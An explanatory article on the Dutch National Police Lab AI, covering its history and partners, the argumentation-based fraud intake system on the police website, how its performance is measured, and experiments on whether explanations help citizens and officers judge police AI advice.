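# The National Police Lab AI of the Dutch Police and Utrecht University

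## What is the National Police Lab AI, and who runs it?

The National Police Lab AI (in Dutch, Nationaal Politielab AI) is a research lab that the Dutch police run with universities. Its researchers develop artificial intelligence for police work and study what happens when officers and citizens use it. Some of their programs search large collections of digital evidence, others help to sort reports from the public, and one predicts the route of a fleeing suspect. The branch at Utrecht University, led by the AI researcher Floris Bex, is best known for the intake system on the police website. This program asks questions of people who report online trade fraud, such as a fake web shop that takes payment and never delivers, and advises them whether to file an official report.

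In Utrecht University's *About the National Policelab AI*, the partners say they aim to develop state-of-the-art AI that improves security in the Netherlands "in a social, legal and ethical way". The police had more specific reasons, which justice minister F.B.J. Grapperhaus set out for parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2019). Crime was moving online, and the minister expected some offences to go undetected unless the police used AI. Officers also had to understand the technology well enough to investigate criminals who use it. The minister did not want the force to rely too heavily on outside suppliers, because most ready-made products offered too little insight into how they reached a result. The lab therefore includes universities, in what Grapperhaus described as a structural partnership of several years.

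### Two beginnings

Utrecht University was working on police AI before the lab existed. In May 2016 Bex's group began Intelligent Reporting, a project to process cybercrime reports submitted online by citizens. A police innovation subsidy funded the project, according to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. F.J. (Floris) Bex*, and it ran until September 2020. In 2017 Bex hired Bas Testerink, who had finished a doctorate that year, as the lab's first postdoc. Testerink developed the system for fraud reports, which others at the lab have since improved.

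The work in Amsterdam started separately, with the analysis of phone data. In April 2017, NU.nl's *Politie gaat met lab smartphonedata beter analyseren* reported that the police would pay for three researchers in a new "Politielab", with two universities, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and the research institute CWI as partners. The researchers would write software to summarise, at the press of a button, the data from every device seized in an investigation. If two phones held photos from the same place at about the same time, the software could infer that their owners had been together. The Dutch Supreme Court had recently ruled that investigators may not read out a whole smartphone without permission. Theo van der Plas, who headed the police programme for digitalisation and cybercrime, promised that the police would not use the software indiscriminately.

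Three PhD candidates began work at the University of Amsterdam in early 2018, in a lab that Security Management's *de snelle opmars van deep learning* calls the Politielab Data Science, apparently the same venture as the National Police Lab AI. The joint national lab opened in January 2019, according to Utrecht University's *Making the Netherlands safer with artificial intelligence*. Just before the opening, the Dutch IT news site Computable reported that four researchers were about to start in Utrecht, besides the three in Amsterdam, and that most of them were on the police payroll.

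The lab is a member of the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national network in which universities, companies and government bodies develop AI and train people to work with it. Most of ICAI's work is unrelated to policing. It had 29 labs when it announced 17 more in January 2023. The new labs' fields were health care, logistics, media, food and energy, according to NL Times' *€87 million pushed into AI research in Amsterdam* (2023).

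### Researchers with two jobs

Unlike researchers on an ordinary research contract, many of the lab's researchers are also police staff. PhD candidates and postdocs work part-time in police innovation teams in Driebergen and Amsterdam, according to ICAI's *Police AI Lab*. When the lab opened, the police paired the new PhD candidates with experienced officers.

Daphne Odekerken, for example, began a doctorate at Utrecht in September 2018 on dialogue systems (programs that hold a conversation) while working for the police as an AI scientist on the intake of fraud reports. She had a manager at the police and a supervisor, Bex, at the university. Odekerken (2019) explained on a poster introducing herself, in *PhD-programma IT*, that she chose this arrangement because science is sometimes too far from reality, so clever algorithms never get used. By 2021 her thesis research was part of the fraud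 intake and of a second tool that helps police analysts judge whether a web shop is genuine.

Utrecht has a wider programme for such double posts in the public sector. In *Nieuwsbrief September 2021*, its coordinator, Haasbroek (2021), listed thirteen PhD candidates, six at the police and the rest at places such as a ministry, a hospital and the municipality of Utrecht. Thomas Schoegje, at the municipality, was less fortunate than Odekerken, and reported that the organisation preferred research that addressed an internal client's problem. Pure research, together with the moments when colleagues saw the value of the work, took up less than a fifth of Schoegje's time. Researchers at the police lab may fare better, since the lab exists to do research, but a double post still draws them towards their employer's questions, which is one reason the universities' part in police AI is open to dispute.

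Under this model, the lab grew from nine PhD candidates in 2019 to 22 in 2023, according to Bex's (2023) lecture slides, *The National Police Lab AI*. The first nine were all in computer science or AI, while about a third of the 22 were from other fields such as law, media studies and public management. The Utrecht branch now has eleven PhD candidates and three senior researchers, including Testerink and Odekerken, according to Utrecht University's *Members National Policelab AI*. Roos Scheffers, one of the PhD candidates, coordinates the branch.

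Bex founded the lab and is its scientific director. He also holds a chair in Innovation in AI & Law, which Utrecht's computing department shares with its law school, according to Utrecht University's *AI and Law must take each other seriously*. In 2021 Haasbroek's newsletter also listed him as a scientific adviser on AI to the police's national unit, so the lab's director, too, had roles at both the university and the police.

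### Learning from examples, reasoning from rules

Amsterdam used machine learning to extract information from photos, text and video, while Utrecht concentrated on symbolic AI for reasoning with that information and communicating it.

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples. Bex (2019), in *Artificiële intelligentie in de praktijk*, explained it with sentences from fraud reports. Police staff label hundreds of these sentences by hand, marking "I paid 200" as a payment and "I transferred nothing" as no payment. With enough examples, the program learns that words like "pay" and "transfer" indicate a payment unless the sentence also contains a word like "nothing" or "not", and it can then label new sentences. Nobody writes that rule down, and it will sometimes fail. For example, the program may well label "I would pay him" as a payment, even though no payment took place.

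Symbolic AI works from facts and rules that people have written out. In one of Bex's examples, from the drug trade, a person who has contacted both a wholesaler and a client is a retailer. Such rules can also show investigators that they are missing an inland distributor if they have identified an importer and a retailer but nobody in between.

Rule-based systems need someone to write the rules, and they only work when cases are regular enough to fit them. In the 1980s researchers hoped that rule-based "expert systems" would take over the work of lawyers and even judges. Bex told his audience that this never happened because law turned out to be much more than applying rules. He would therefore use each technique for what it does well, with machine learning to pick information out of messy text and images, and rules to draw the conclusion, at least in a narrow domain where the law is known.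 The fraud intake works this way.

Rules also appeal to a police force because people can read them. Explainable AI refers to methods that let people see why an AI system reached a conclusion. Symbolic AI is easier to explain because the program can list the facts and rules it used, and a lawyer who thinks a rule is wrong can point to it. A machine-learning model has no such list. Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI* describes a Utrecht project in which the model marks the words or sentences in a text that explain its label. In a fraud report labelled "paid", that might be the sentence in which the buyer mentions paying in good faith. The explanation has to match what the model really did, and the user has to understand it. A highlighted phrase can be clear and convincing even if the model relied on something else.

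Another of Bex's arguments for symbolic methods is that language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not very good at logical reasoning or at applying specific laws, as he observed in Utrecht University's *Police and the judiciary should themselves take responsibility*. This argument has weakened as the models have improved, but the argument about transparency has not, because a court may still be unable to check how a model reached a correct answer.

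### Who is still a partner

TU Delft, the technical university, had joined the National Police Lab AI by September 2021 with four PhD candidates. TU Delft (2023) announced other ties with the police, a framework agreement and a new Model-Driven Decisions Lab with five PhD projects, but did not present the new lab as part of the National Police Lab AI.

Amsterdam's position is less clear, because ICAI's entries for the lab's branches, all titled *Police AI Lab*, conflict. The Delft and Amsterdam entries give September 2024 as the end of the University of Amsterdam's partnership, but the Utrecht entry still lists Amsterdam as a partner. The Utrecht entry is most likely out of date, since Utrecht University's own current description lists only the police, Utrecht and Delft. An older Utrecht University description, *National Police Lab AI*, is also still online and lists Utrecht and Amsterdam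 as the only two universities, with Bex and the Amsterdam professor Marcel Worring as directors. ICAI gives no reason for Amsterdam's departure. It says the lab "now operates independently" but does not specify of whom.

### The research lines

The lab groups its work under five headings. The broadest, data-driven police work, is largely about text, because the police store many important facts as free text that a computer cannot easily analyse. Training a model on such text normally requires people to label many examples, which is expensive. A PhD project in Utrecht University's *Data-driven police work* tries to reduce that cost through active learning. The program shows a person one document at a time, the person marks whether it is relevant, and the program uses those answers to choose better documents to show next.

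The lab's research on responsible and transparent AI includes work on explanations and, more recently, a project on bias. In 2025, Evelien van der Laan, a data researcher at the police, began a doctorate on whether police datasets contain errors or biases, for instance because of how officers collect the data, and how these affect models trained on the datasets. According to Utrecht University's *Two new PhD candidates start at AI Labs*, she also wants to build practical tools for dealing with the problem. The lab took up this fairly basic question six years after it opened, although the minister had already named bias as a concern in the 2019 letter.

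Simulation and optimisation covers models of complex systems. In one project, researchers use knowledge of roads and suspects' behaviour to predict where someone will flee after a robbery, so that the police can intercept them.

Algopol began working with the lab in September 2020 on a grant from the Dutch research council NWO. It studies how the police organise their use of algorithms, and whether openness and attention to public values make citizens trust that use more. One of its studies tested how members of the public responded to explanations of the fraud intake's advice. Utrecht University's *ALGOPOL* (2023) presents the project as independent academic research but also states that its results help to enhance the legitimacy of the police, which is an odd claim to make in advance about independent research.

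### AI4Intelligence: from data to evidence

The fifth line, AI4Intelligence, aims to turn large volumes of text, images and other data into evidence that a court can trust and admit. This problem was already present in the 2017 plan for seized phones. Software that uses two people's photos to place them together may give a detective a useful lead, but in court the defence will want to know how the software reached that result and how often it is wrong.

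NWO awarded the grant in 2022. University of Amsterdam's *AI4Intelligence project granted* (2022) names Worring as leader and says that AI tools could speed up the search for evidence, but that there were no clear legal rules for them. The researchers therefore want to develop the tools, study how investigators use them and work on the legal rules at the same time. The grant pays for five PhD students and for applied researchers.

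The legal research covers the requirements and safeguards that police AI needs in investigation and intelligence work. The organisational research covers how individual investigators and the wider police organisation use the tools. Scheffers's doctorate connects these questions to Utrecht's speciality. According to *R.J. (Roos) Scheffers MSc*, the work uses knowledge-based (symbolic) AI to help intelligence staff make sense of complex cases. It should also show lawyers, judges and prosecutors how a piece of AI-generated evidence was produced, so that they can contest it.

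The consortium is much larger than the lab. Utrecht University's *AI4Intelligence* lists the University of Amsterdam, the Free University Amsterdam, Eindhoven University of Technology, the police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute among the partners. Universities of applied sciences in Leiden and The Hague also take part. The police, the forensic institute, the research organisation TNO and seven companies share the cost with NWO, so the police are helping to pay for research into the safeguards that would bind them. The project is planned to last five years, so Utrecht and Amsterdam should keep working together on police AI well after September 2024.

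## How does the police's online fraud form decide what to ask?

The Dutch police receive around 40,000 reports of online trade fraud a year. Until 2019, people filed them on a fixed web form, with boxes for details such as the seller's bank account and a free-text box for what had happened. At the start of the project in 2016, Bex, Peters and Testerink explained in *A.I. for Online Criminal Complaints* that the form could not ask about missing information the way an officer at a police station can. Analysts at the national centre for internet fraud had to read every report and often had to ask the sender questions before they could decide whether it was fraud.

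When the police launched the intake system in September 2019, they wanted more complete reports and fewer unfounded ones. Gijs van der Linden of the national centre estimated at the time, in Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*, that about 10,000 of the 42,000 reports a year were unfounded.

Citizens could hardly have known what to write, because the legal definition of fraud is not obvious. Under Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, a fraudster induces someone to hand over property, for instance by using a false name, cunning tricks or a web of fabrications, and intends to benefit unlawfully. A buyer does not have a fraud case just because the seller's low price persuaded them to pay. If the seller also imitated a trusted shop, a conviction is much more likely. The intake system's main rule comes from Article 326, although Dutch law also has a separate Article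 326e on online trade fraud, which the justice ministry's research centre has studied (WODC, 2025).

### From free text to facts

*Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), the doctoral thesis behind the system, gives a made-up report as an example. A buyer finds a PlayStation on eBay. The seller claims to live far away, in Aberdeen, so they agree that the seller will send it. Two weeks later, the buyer still has not received anything. The buyer does not say in the report whether they paid.

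The system first searches the text for facts it can use, such as a payment or a missing delivery. The lab had planned to use machine learning for this step, as Odekerken described in an early design. After trying several methods, it chose regular expressions, which are search patterns that developers write by hand. The thesis does not explain the choice, but such patterns need no labelled examples, and a developer can see why one matched. They can also fail because of a small error, such as the misspelling in the PlayStation report, so the next screen shows citizens the facts the system found and lets them correct mistakes.

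### Arguments and attacks

The confirmed facts then go into a program for computational argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI in which programs build arguments for and against a claim and work out which to accept. The program's rules have the form "if these conditions hold, then usually this conclusion follows", which allows for exceptions.

An argument starts from facts and applies one or more rules to reach a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts the other's conclusion or a step that the other reached by a rule. No argument can attack a fact, because the program treats facts as certain once the citizen has confirmed them.

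*Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports* (Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a buyer who has paid, waited a reasonable time and received nothing, and whose seller used a false address. Under one rule, the wait means that the seller never sent the package, and under a further rule, this is fraud. But the buyer also has a note from the delivery service, which came when nobody was home and returned the package to the sender. The package was therefore sent, which defeats the argument for fraud. The argument that the seller deceived the buyer about the address still stands.

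Sometimes two arguments attack each other and neither is stronger. For example, a web shop's address may be a misspelling of a popular shop's name, which suggests deception, while a trustmark company lists the shop as a member, which suggests the opposite. The lab handles such conflicts with a cautious standard called grounded semantics. The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. It accepts none of the remaining arguments, so neither argument about the web shop would count.

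A claim can therefore have one of four statuses:

- no argument supports it;
- the program accepts an argument for it;
- accepted arguments defeat every argument for it;
- there is an unresolved conflict.

Odekerken kept these apart because the police need to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that clears someone.

### When to stop asking

Under a simplified version of the police's rules, a case is fraud if the buyer paid, the product did not arrive and there was a deceptive trick. A fake tracking code or a fake payment counts as a trick. It is already clear from the PlayStation report that the product did not arrive, which leaves three open facts: whether the buyer paid, whether there was a fake tracking code and whether there was a fake payment.

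Each of these may turn out true, turn out false or stay unknown, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible futures. An argument for fraud exists only if the buyer paid and at least one trick is true. The buyer paid in nine of the futures. Neither trick is true in four of those nine, which leaves five with an argument for fraud.

A conclusion is stable if no further answer could change its status. A question is relevant if its answer could belong to a set of answers that would make the conclusion stable, where every answer in the set is needed. At the start, all three questions are relevant. "Not paid" would make the conclusion stable by itself, and ruling out both tricks would do so without any question about payment. The developers gave every question a priority, and the system asks the relevant question with the highest priority. If that is the question about payment, the conversation can go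 as follows.

| Answers so far | Possible futures | Futures with an argument for fraud | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product not delivered | 27 | 5 | Ask about payment |
| Not paid | 9 | 0 | Stop |
| Paid | 9 | 5 | Ask about the tracking code |
| Paid, fake tracking code | 3 | 3 | Stop |
| Paid, no fake tracking code | 3 | 1 | Ask about a fake payment |

A buyer who has not paid never sees a question about tracking codes, and a buyer who reports a fake code can skip the question about fake payments. A decision tree could choose the questions this way for three facts, but Bex and colleagues rejected one for the real system because the subtle details of fraud cases would be hard to capture and maintain in a large tree.

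Once the conclusion is stable, the system gives its advice. Odekerken considered it especially important to give reasons when the system advises someone not to file a report. The developers listed every minimal set of facts that leads to this advice and wrote an explanation for each by hand. One explanation is that the case is probably not fraud because the citizen tried to buy from a trusted web shop. The system shows the first explanation that matches the facts in the report.

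### Five million possible futures

The real system has 43 rules and 15 facts it can ask about. It chooses among seven outcomes, which include accepting the report, consulting a human expert and treating the matter as a civil case. Three possibilities for each fact would give 14,348,907 combinations. The lab reduced this to 5,443,200 by excluding those that make no sense, such as a fake proof of delivery for a package that nobody ordered.

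The obvious way to check stability is to work out the conclusion in every possible future. When Odekerken tried this on a small example with eight unknown facts, it took more than two and a half seconds. Each additional unknown fact triples the work, so 15 unknown facts would take about an hour and a half, and 20 would take more than two weeks. Odekerken, Bex and colleagues wrote in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (2022) that efficiency problems had kept systems of this kind from widespread use.

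A better method can skip many futures, but Odekerken proved that checking whether a conclusion is stable is hard in general. A single future with a different status shows that the conclusion is not stable, but showing that it is stable requires ruling out every such future. The problem is coNP-complete, which means that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve it both exactly and quickly for every possible set of rules. Finding the relevant questions is even harder.

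The lab therefore built a fast, approximate method. For each statement and each rule, it tracks which of the four statuses are still possible. It goes through the rules repeatedly and crosses out statuses that the known facts exclude. When only one status is left for a conclusion, the method labels that conclusion stable. In a test on 160,000 sets of answers to the police's questions, a check took 1.7 milliseconds on average.

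Odekerken proved that this method never reports stability too early, but it can fail to detect that a conclusion is already stable. In one example, a citizen has received money but sent none. Under the example's rules, neither a buyer who sent no money nor a seller who received payment can be a victim, so fraud is impossible. The fast method doesn't detect this because it combines half of the buyer's case with half of the seller's, without recognizing that the citizen would have to be both.

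Such failures were rare in Odekerken's tests on artificial sets of rules, where the method mislabelled 69 of 117,521 stable statements. They are also fairly harmless, since the worst result is an unnecessary question. If the method instead labelled unstable statements as stable, the system could give advice before it had a decisive fact.

After the lab built the intake system, Odekerken and other researchers developed an exact method that made the compromise unnecessary. It uses a general-purpose logic solver and can be very slow in the worst case, but on the largest artificial rule sets it took about a third of the fast method's time. On the police's own rules, both methods took less than a hundredth of a second.

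### Why people wrote the rules

The alternative was to train a program on old reports to predict what an analyst would decide. Researchers tried this, and Schraagen and colleagues reported an F1 score of 95.2% for reports that analysts accepted but only 67.5% for those they discarded. An F1 score combines the share of a program's picks that are correct with the share of the right cases it finds. The program also did not produce useful explanations. It might show that words such as "never" and "tickets" made acceptance 80% likely, when the police would want to know that someone had paid for tickets that never arrived.

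The system had to ask for missing facts because predicting the decision would not have supplied them. In 2018 the lab planned to let the system learn which questions to ask, with a small penalty for each question and a large reward for reaching a stable conclusion. Odekerken reports that the lab soon abandoned this plan. Training would have required reports with all the relevant questions and answers, but these did not exist because analysts often had no time to ask everything, which was the problem the intake system was meant to solve.

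The lab wrote the rules together with police experts and the Public Prosecution Service. The conditions for fraud were fairly easy to write down, but the counterarguments were harder. For example, the police do not accept a fraud report until five days after the promised delivery date. They later decided to accept reports of attempted fraud too, where the buyer sees through the seller in time and does not pay. In the real system, unlike in the simplified example, "not paid" therefore does not rule out a report. The experts found it hard to say whether someone who reports an attempt should also have to wait five days. The lab built a tool that shows how each added fact changes the conclusions, and asked the experts to judge sample cases instead of abstract rules.

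In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, Scheffers asked five AI and law researchers in December 2025 to build a small fraud system of this kind. They worked from Article 326 and posts from a consumer forum about nine kinds of fraud. They had 75 minutes, which Scheffers knew was too little time to finish. Three worked without a language model, while the other two were allowed to use one and chose ChatGPT.

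The pair with ChatGPT started faster and felt less overwhelmed. But the article was too general for ChatGPT to produce rules that fitted the forum posts. When the pair gave it the posts instead, its rules were too specific to apply to other cases, so they went back to the article and wrote their own. Their rules made tricks a form of unlawful benefit, although the article treats the two as separate requirements. The group without ChatGPT kept them separate and came closer to the law, though it also made mistakes.

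That group also had trouble giving weight to weak signs of fraud, such as an offer that is too good to be true, because the tool only had rules and an order of preference between them. Its members kept returning to whether a missing fact counts as false or as unknown, a distinction on which the whole method of possible futures depends. The study had five participants, none of them an expert in criminal law, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the differences between the groups. It does suggest that writing such rules is hard even for people who know the field, and the police will need someone to keep doing it as the law and the fraudsters' methods change.

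### How well it works

By the time of Odekerken's 2024 thesis, people had used the system more than 300,000 times. Analysts agreed with its advice on about 85% of the reports citizens submitted, and users gave it an average of 4.3 out of 5 in a poll that appeared right after they finished. The poll shows that people did not mind the questions, but it came too early for them to know whether the advice was good.

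The 85% is harder to interpret because some disagreements between the system and the analysts are not the system's errors. Analysts usually decide without relying on the system's advice, which makes the comparison more meaningful, but they can be wrong. They may also know more by the time they decide, for instance because other complaints have since shown that a web shop is fraudulent.

The 85% agreement rate is also not clearly better than what a much simpler program would achieve. Before the system existed, analysts discarded only 16% of reports, so a program that told everyone to file a report would have matched their decisions 84% of the time. This comparison is rough, since the real system has seven outcomes and the mix of reports has probably changed. Agreement rates for each type of advice would be more informative.

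The most serious gap is that no analyst sees the cases of people who follow the system's advice not to file, so a wrong recommendation to them isn't counted in the 85% figure. The police could look for such errors by having analysts review a random sample of these abandoned reports.

When the system launched, it first asked people whether they wanted its help, and they could return to the old form at any step, according to Medemblik Actueel, a local news site. The entry *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of algorithms, still listed the system as in use in November 2025. According to the entry, citizens can always ignore the system's advice, and the police process every report they receive, whatever the system concluded. This does not protect people who decide not to file because they trust a mistaken recommendation.

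According to the register, a digital tool in Dutch can be difficult for people who struggle with Dutch or with computers. The police asked TNO to study whether people could understand and use it, and followed the recommendations on language and design.

The field for an impact assessment is blank because, according to a note, the tool is part of an existing online form and collects no new data. The claim about new data is hard to reconcile with a system designed to ask additional questions, although analysts would have asked many of them later anyway. The note also does not address the harm to a fraud victim whom the system wrongly dissuades from filing a report.

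## Do explanations help people judge and correct police AI?

The intake system gives a reason when it advises someone not to file a report, and much of the lab's research is about such explanations. They can serve different purposes. The police want citizens to trust good advice, officers need to notice wrong advice, and developers need to find bias in a model before anyone relies on it. These aims can conflict, because an explanation that persuades a fraud victim to accept mistaken advice increases trust but makes the mistake harder to correct.

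### Citizens' trust in the advice

Esther Nieuwenhuizen, then a PhD candidate in the Algopol project, tested explanations on members of the public. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), which Bex co-authored, describes two survey experiments with a mock version of the intake system. Participants filled in a report of online fraud, received advice and decided whether to file the report. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers randomly varied the explanation that came with it.

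The first experiment had 717 participants. Some read a procedural explanation of how the system arrives at its advice, some read the reasons for the particular advice given, and others read both. Explanations greatly increased trust. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, added advice on what else the citizen could do, which had a "limited but real" effect.

Accounts of the first experiment differ on whether the type of explanation matters. In January 2021, ALGOPOL (2021) reported that giving reasons for the specific decision increased trust substantially, while procedural information had only a small effect. The police then asked Nieuwenhuizen to put the findings into practice. Later that year, the researchers described the differences between types as limited. The final article, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), concludes that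 any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. It suggests that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

If that is right, people are not using the explanation to check the advice, and an explanation would probably make them trust a wrong recommendation more too. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025) warns that users may rely blindly on a result simply because it comes with an explanation. The paper has a corresponding author at Europol, the EU police agency.

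Nieuwenhuizen's experiments could not test this, because all participants received advice of the same quality. Researchers would have to give some participants wrong advice and see whether the explanation helped them reject it. It might well help in some cases. For example, a victim who reads that the case is probably not fraud because the shop is trusted can object that the site was a copy of that shop. But if explanations just make most people more willing to follow the advice, better explanations would lead more victims to wrongly decide not to file a report.

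### Officers and their own judgement

Explanations of the intake system's advice matter less to police staff. Algopol also studied employees who work with the system, and reports that the system can help them by structuring information but that its advice is not relevant to their work. The lab's researchers used a different system, which predicts where a suspect will flee, to study how explanations affect officers.

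*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock version of this system on Dutch police officers. Four local departments sent the survey to about 400 officers in May 2021, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios, giving 294 responses. In each scenario, officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and chose one of two locations to help close off the area.

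The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location they would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to escape by fast car on the highway. The mock system randomly recommended either the location near the highway or the other one, and gave some of the officers a short explanation. It explained the highway location by saying that robbers often flee that way, and the other by saying that choosing it would keep the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town.

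Officers rated their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against the officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with their usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.38 points more when it matched their judgement, a statistically significant difference. Explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points, which was not significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so a larger study might still find a small benefit. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, though this result was only just significant.

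Selten and colleagues concluded that officers trust AI when it confirms what they already think, rather than blindly. This is a little too strong, since officers' trust was above the midpoint of the scale even for unexplained advice that contradicted their judgement. Still, the finding casts doubt on the idea that a human in the loop will correct a system's errors. An officer may reject bad advice that looks odd, but is likely to miss an error that fits the officer's own prejudice. It would also be hard for a fair system to change a biased officer's mind. The researchers therefore wanted the police to have organisational safeguards as well.

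The experiment measured trust but not the ability to catch errors, because neither location was wrong. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study that did include wrong answers. In it, 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience decided where to send patrols. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked a location, saw a mock AI system's recommendation and made a final choice. The researchers made the AI right in four rounds and wrong in the other four. Participants saw either no explanation, a text explanation, a visual explanation or both.

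No type of explanation made people better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The retired officers picked the correct location in about four of the eight rounds, and the larger group in about three. Retired officers who saw the combined explanation reported more trust than the other retired officers (an average of 61 against 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but they did not make better decisions. Because only 12 officers were spread over four groups, that difference in trust could easily be due to chance. The larger group showed no such difference, although its members rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation. Twelve people in the larger group said they simply followed the AI when an explanation was hard to understand.

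The retired officers began with fairly high trust in predictive policing, averaging 7.2 out of 10, although the paper's title may suggest that participants generally rejected the system as biased. The title comes from a comment in that group, which the paper links to the views of one officer who had rated their trust at 2 and received no explanations during the experiment. The comment is an objection to predictive policing itself, which the experiment did not test. Mehrotra and colleagues left the ethics of predictive policing out of their study, although they noted research showing that such systems can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of actual crime rates. The Dutch police have since ended their own crime prediction system.

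The National Police Lab AI had no evident part in this study. The authors worked at universities in Delft, Leiden and Hamburg. Delft is one of the lab's partner universities, but neither the authors' affiliations nor their funders include the lab.

The experiment also does not fairly test every kind of explanation. Its designers decided in advance which locations were correct, and participants could not investigate further. An explanation can expose an error only if it contains something the reader can recognise as wrong or check. Researchers connected with the lab have moved towards this view since the 2023 experiment. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), which uses examples from the lab's research, treats explanation as one of several influences on whether an officer relies on AI appropriately. Ideally, an explanation gives the officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check the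 advice. It also has to suit the job. Dutch police employees who worked with a text classifier considered usability and usefulness very important, according to *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*.

### Choosing which arguments to show

A program that reasons with arguments has to select which ones to show an officer, because the full list would often be too long to read. In the earlier example of the undelivered package, the delivery note explains why the program rejects the claim that the seller never sent anything. The seller's false address is irrelevant to that claim, so the program should leave it out.

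Scheffers, Bex and Borg (2024), in *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, tested two formal versions of this idea, related admissibility and directly related admissibility. A set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack each other and together counter every attack on them. Relatedness also requires the arguments in an explanation to be connected through attacks. Participants chose arguments to explain another argument, and the researchers compared these choices with the explanations the definitions produce. They found both definitions cognitively plausible, which is encouraging because researchers had borrowed such ideas from social and cognitive science without testing them. But the participants were making explanations, so the study does not show that reading one helps people find a mistake.

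An explanation can be shorter still if the program can take into account what the user expected instead. When people ask why, they often mean "why this rather than that?" Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, showed how a program can answer such questions by presenting only the arguments that both support the actual conclusion and defeat the expected one.

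In one example, a web shop is the subject of a complaint and has a suspicious address. Such a shop would normally count as fraudulent, unless the customer withdraws the complaint or the address is registered with the Chamber of Commerce. If an analyst asks why the shop is fraudulent rather than cleared by its registration, the relevant answer is that the registration is no longer valid, and the explanation can leave out the complaint. Because the program records explicitly which arguments attack each other, it can also work out likely alternatives when the user has not named one.

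### The web shop classifier

The lab combined several of these ideas when it designed a tool for judging web shops. Analysts at the national centre for internet fraud check suspicious shops by hand, and mistakes in either direction can be serious. The police have shops they judge fraudulent taken offline, while a shop that passes the check can go on a list of trusted shops for the intake system. If a fraudulent shop got onto that list, the system could advise its victims not to file a report.

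In *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, Odekerken and Bex (2020) proposed a classifier that starts from the shop's web address. The program downloads the site's pages, extracts features such as a trustmark logo, and queries outside organisations for more information. It then applies rules to turn these features into factors for or against the shop. For example, if the site shows a trustmark logo but the trustmark company has no record of the shop, the program adds the factor "uses fake hallmark logo". A secure connection counts in the shop's favour. As in the intake system, the program keeps only the factors whose arguments withstand counterarguments.

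The program next compares the shop with earlier cases that analysts decided. A new shop counts as "mala fide" (fraudulent) if it is at least as bad as an earlier mala fide shop, meaning that it has every bad factor of the earlier shop and no good factor that the earlier shop lacked. The same test in reverse determines whether a shop counts as "bona fide" (genuine).

Suppose analysts once judged a shop with a fake logo and a secure connection to be mala fide. A new shop with a fake logo, a foreign bank account and no secure connection is worse, so it is mala fide too. Another shop has the fake logo and the secure connection but also a valid VAT number, a good factor the earlier shop did not have, so the earlier case does not determine the outcome. If no other case does either, the answer is "undecided". An analyst then makes the decision, which becomes a new case for later comparisons.

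This method does not weigh the factors against each other, so doubtful judgements cannot be hidden inside a score. But it depends heavily on the analysts' decisions. If an analyst wrongly approves an undecided shop, the program will approve every later shop that looks at least as good.

Odekerken and Bex were also concerned about what they called the control problem, in which an analyst relies too much on the program and stops noticing its errors. Their main remedy is to show which missing facts could still change the advice. In their example, the program classifies a shop as bona fide because its Chamber of Commerce number exists and its VAT number is valid, and it shows a similar shop from an earlier case. A fraudster could have copied both numbers from a real company, so the program also shows that the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, and that the analyst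 can check this by making a payment.

The program chooses these suggestions using a variation of the stability method from the intake system. The analyst can also overrule a feature that the program got wrong or add a factor missing from the program. For example, if the program detects a trustmark logo but the analyst cannot find one on the site, the analyst's observation overrides the program's. New factors matter because fraudsters adapt. Researchers who removed counterfeit shops from the Dutch .nl domain had found that the shops' makers changed their methods in response to the first detection system.

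This design is promising, given the experiments with officers. People are most likely to miss an error when the advice agrees with their own view, and the classifier gives them something to check even then. It also gives them a concrete task, whereas they can accept a reason for the advice without further work. However, the suggestions can only include facts that the rules already cover, so spotting a new trick still depends on an alert analyst.

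No test has shown that the design prevents uncritical acceptance. The 2020 paper is a proposal written while the police were building the tool, and reports no experiment with analysts. The follow-up papers that ICAI lists for 2023 are about the theory of reasoning from earlier cases when some facts are unknown. In a fairly simple test, researchers could have analysts judge shops for which the program's advice is sometimes wrong, provide suggestions for half of them and none for the other half, and count how many errors each group caught.

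### Finding bias in a model

Developers, unlike citizens or officers, can run a model thousands of times and see how it reacts. Marcel Robeer, a co-author of the 2023 experiment with officers, developed methods for this while working for both the police and the university. His doctoral thesis, *Beyond Trust*, defended on 14 November 2025, is about explaining machine-learning models that process text.

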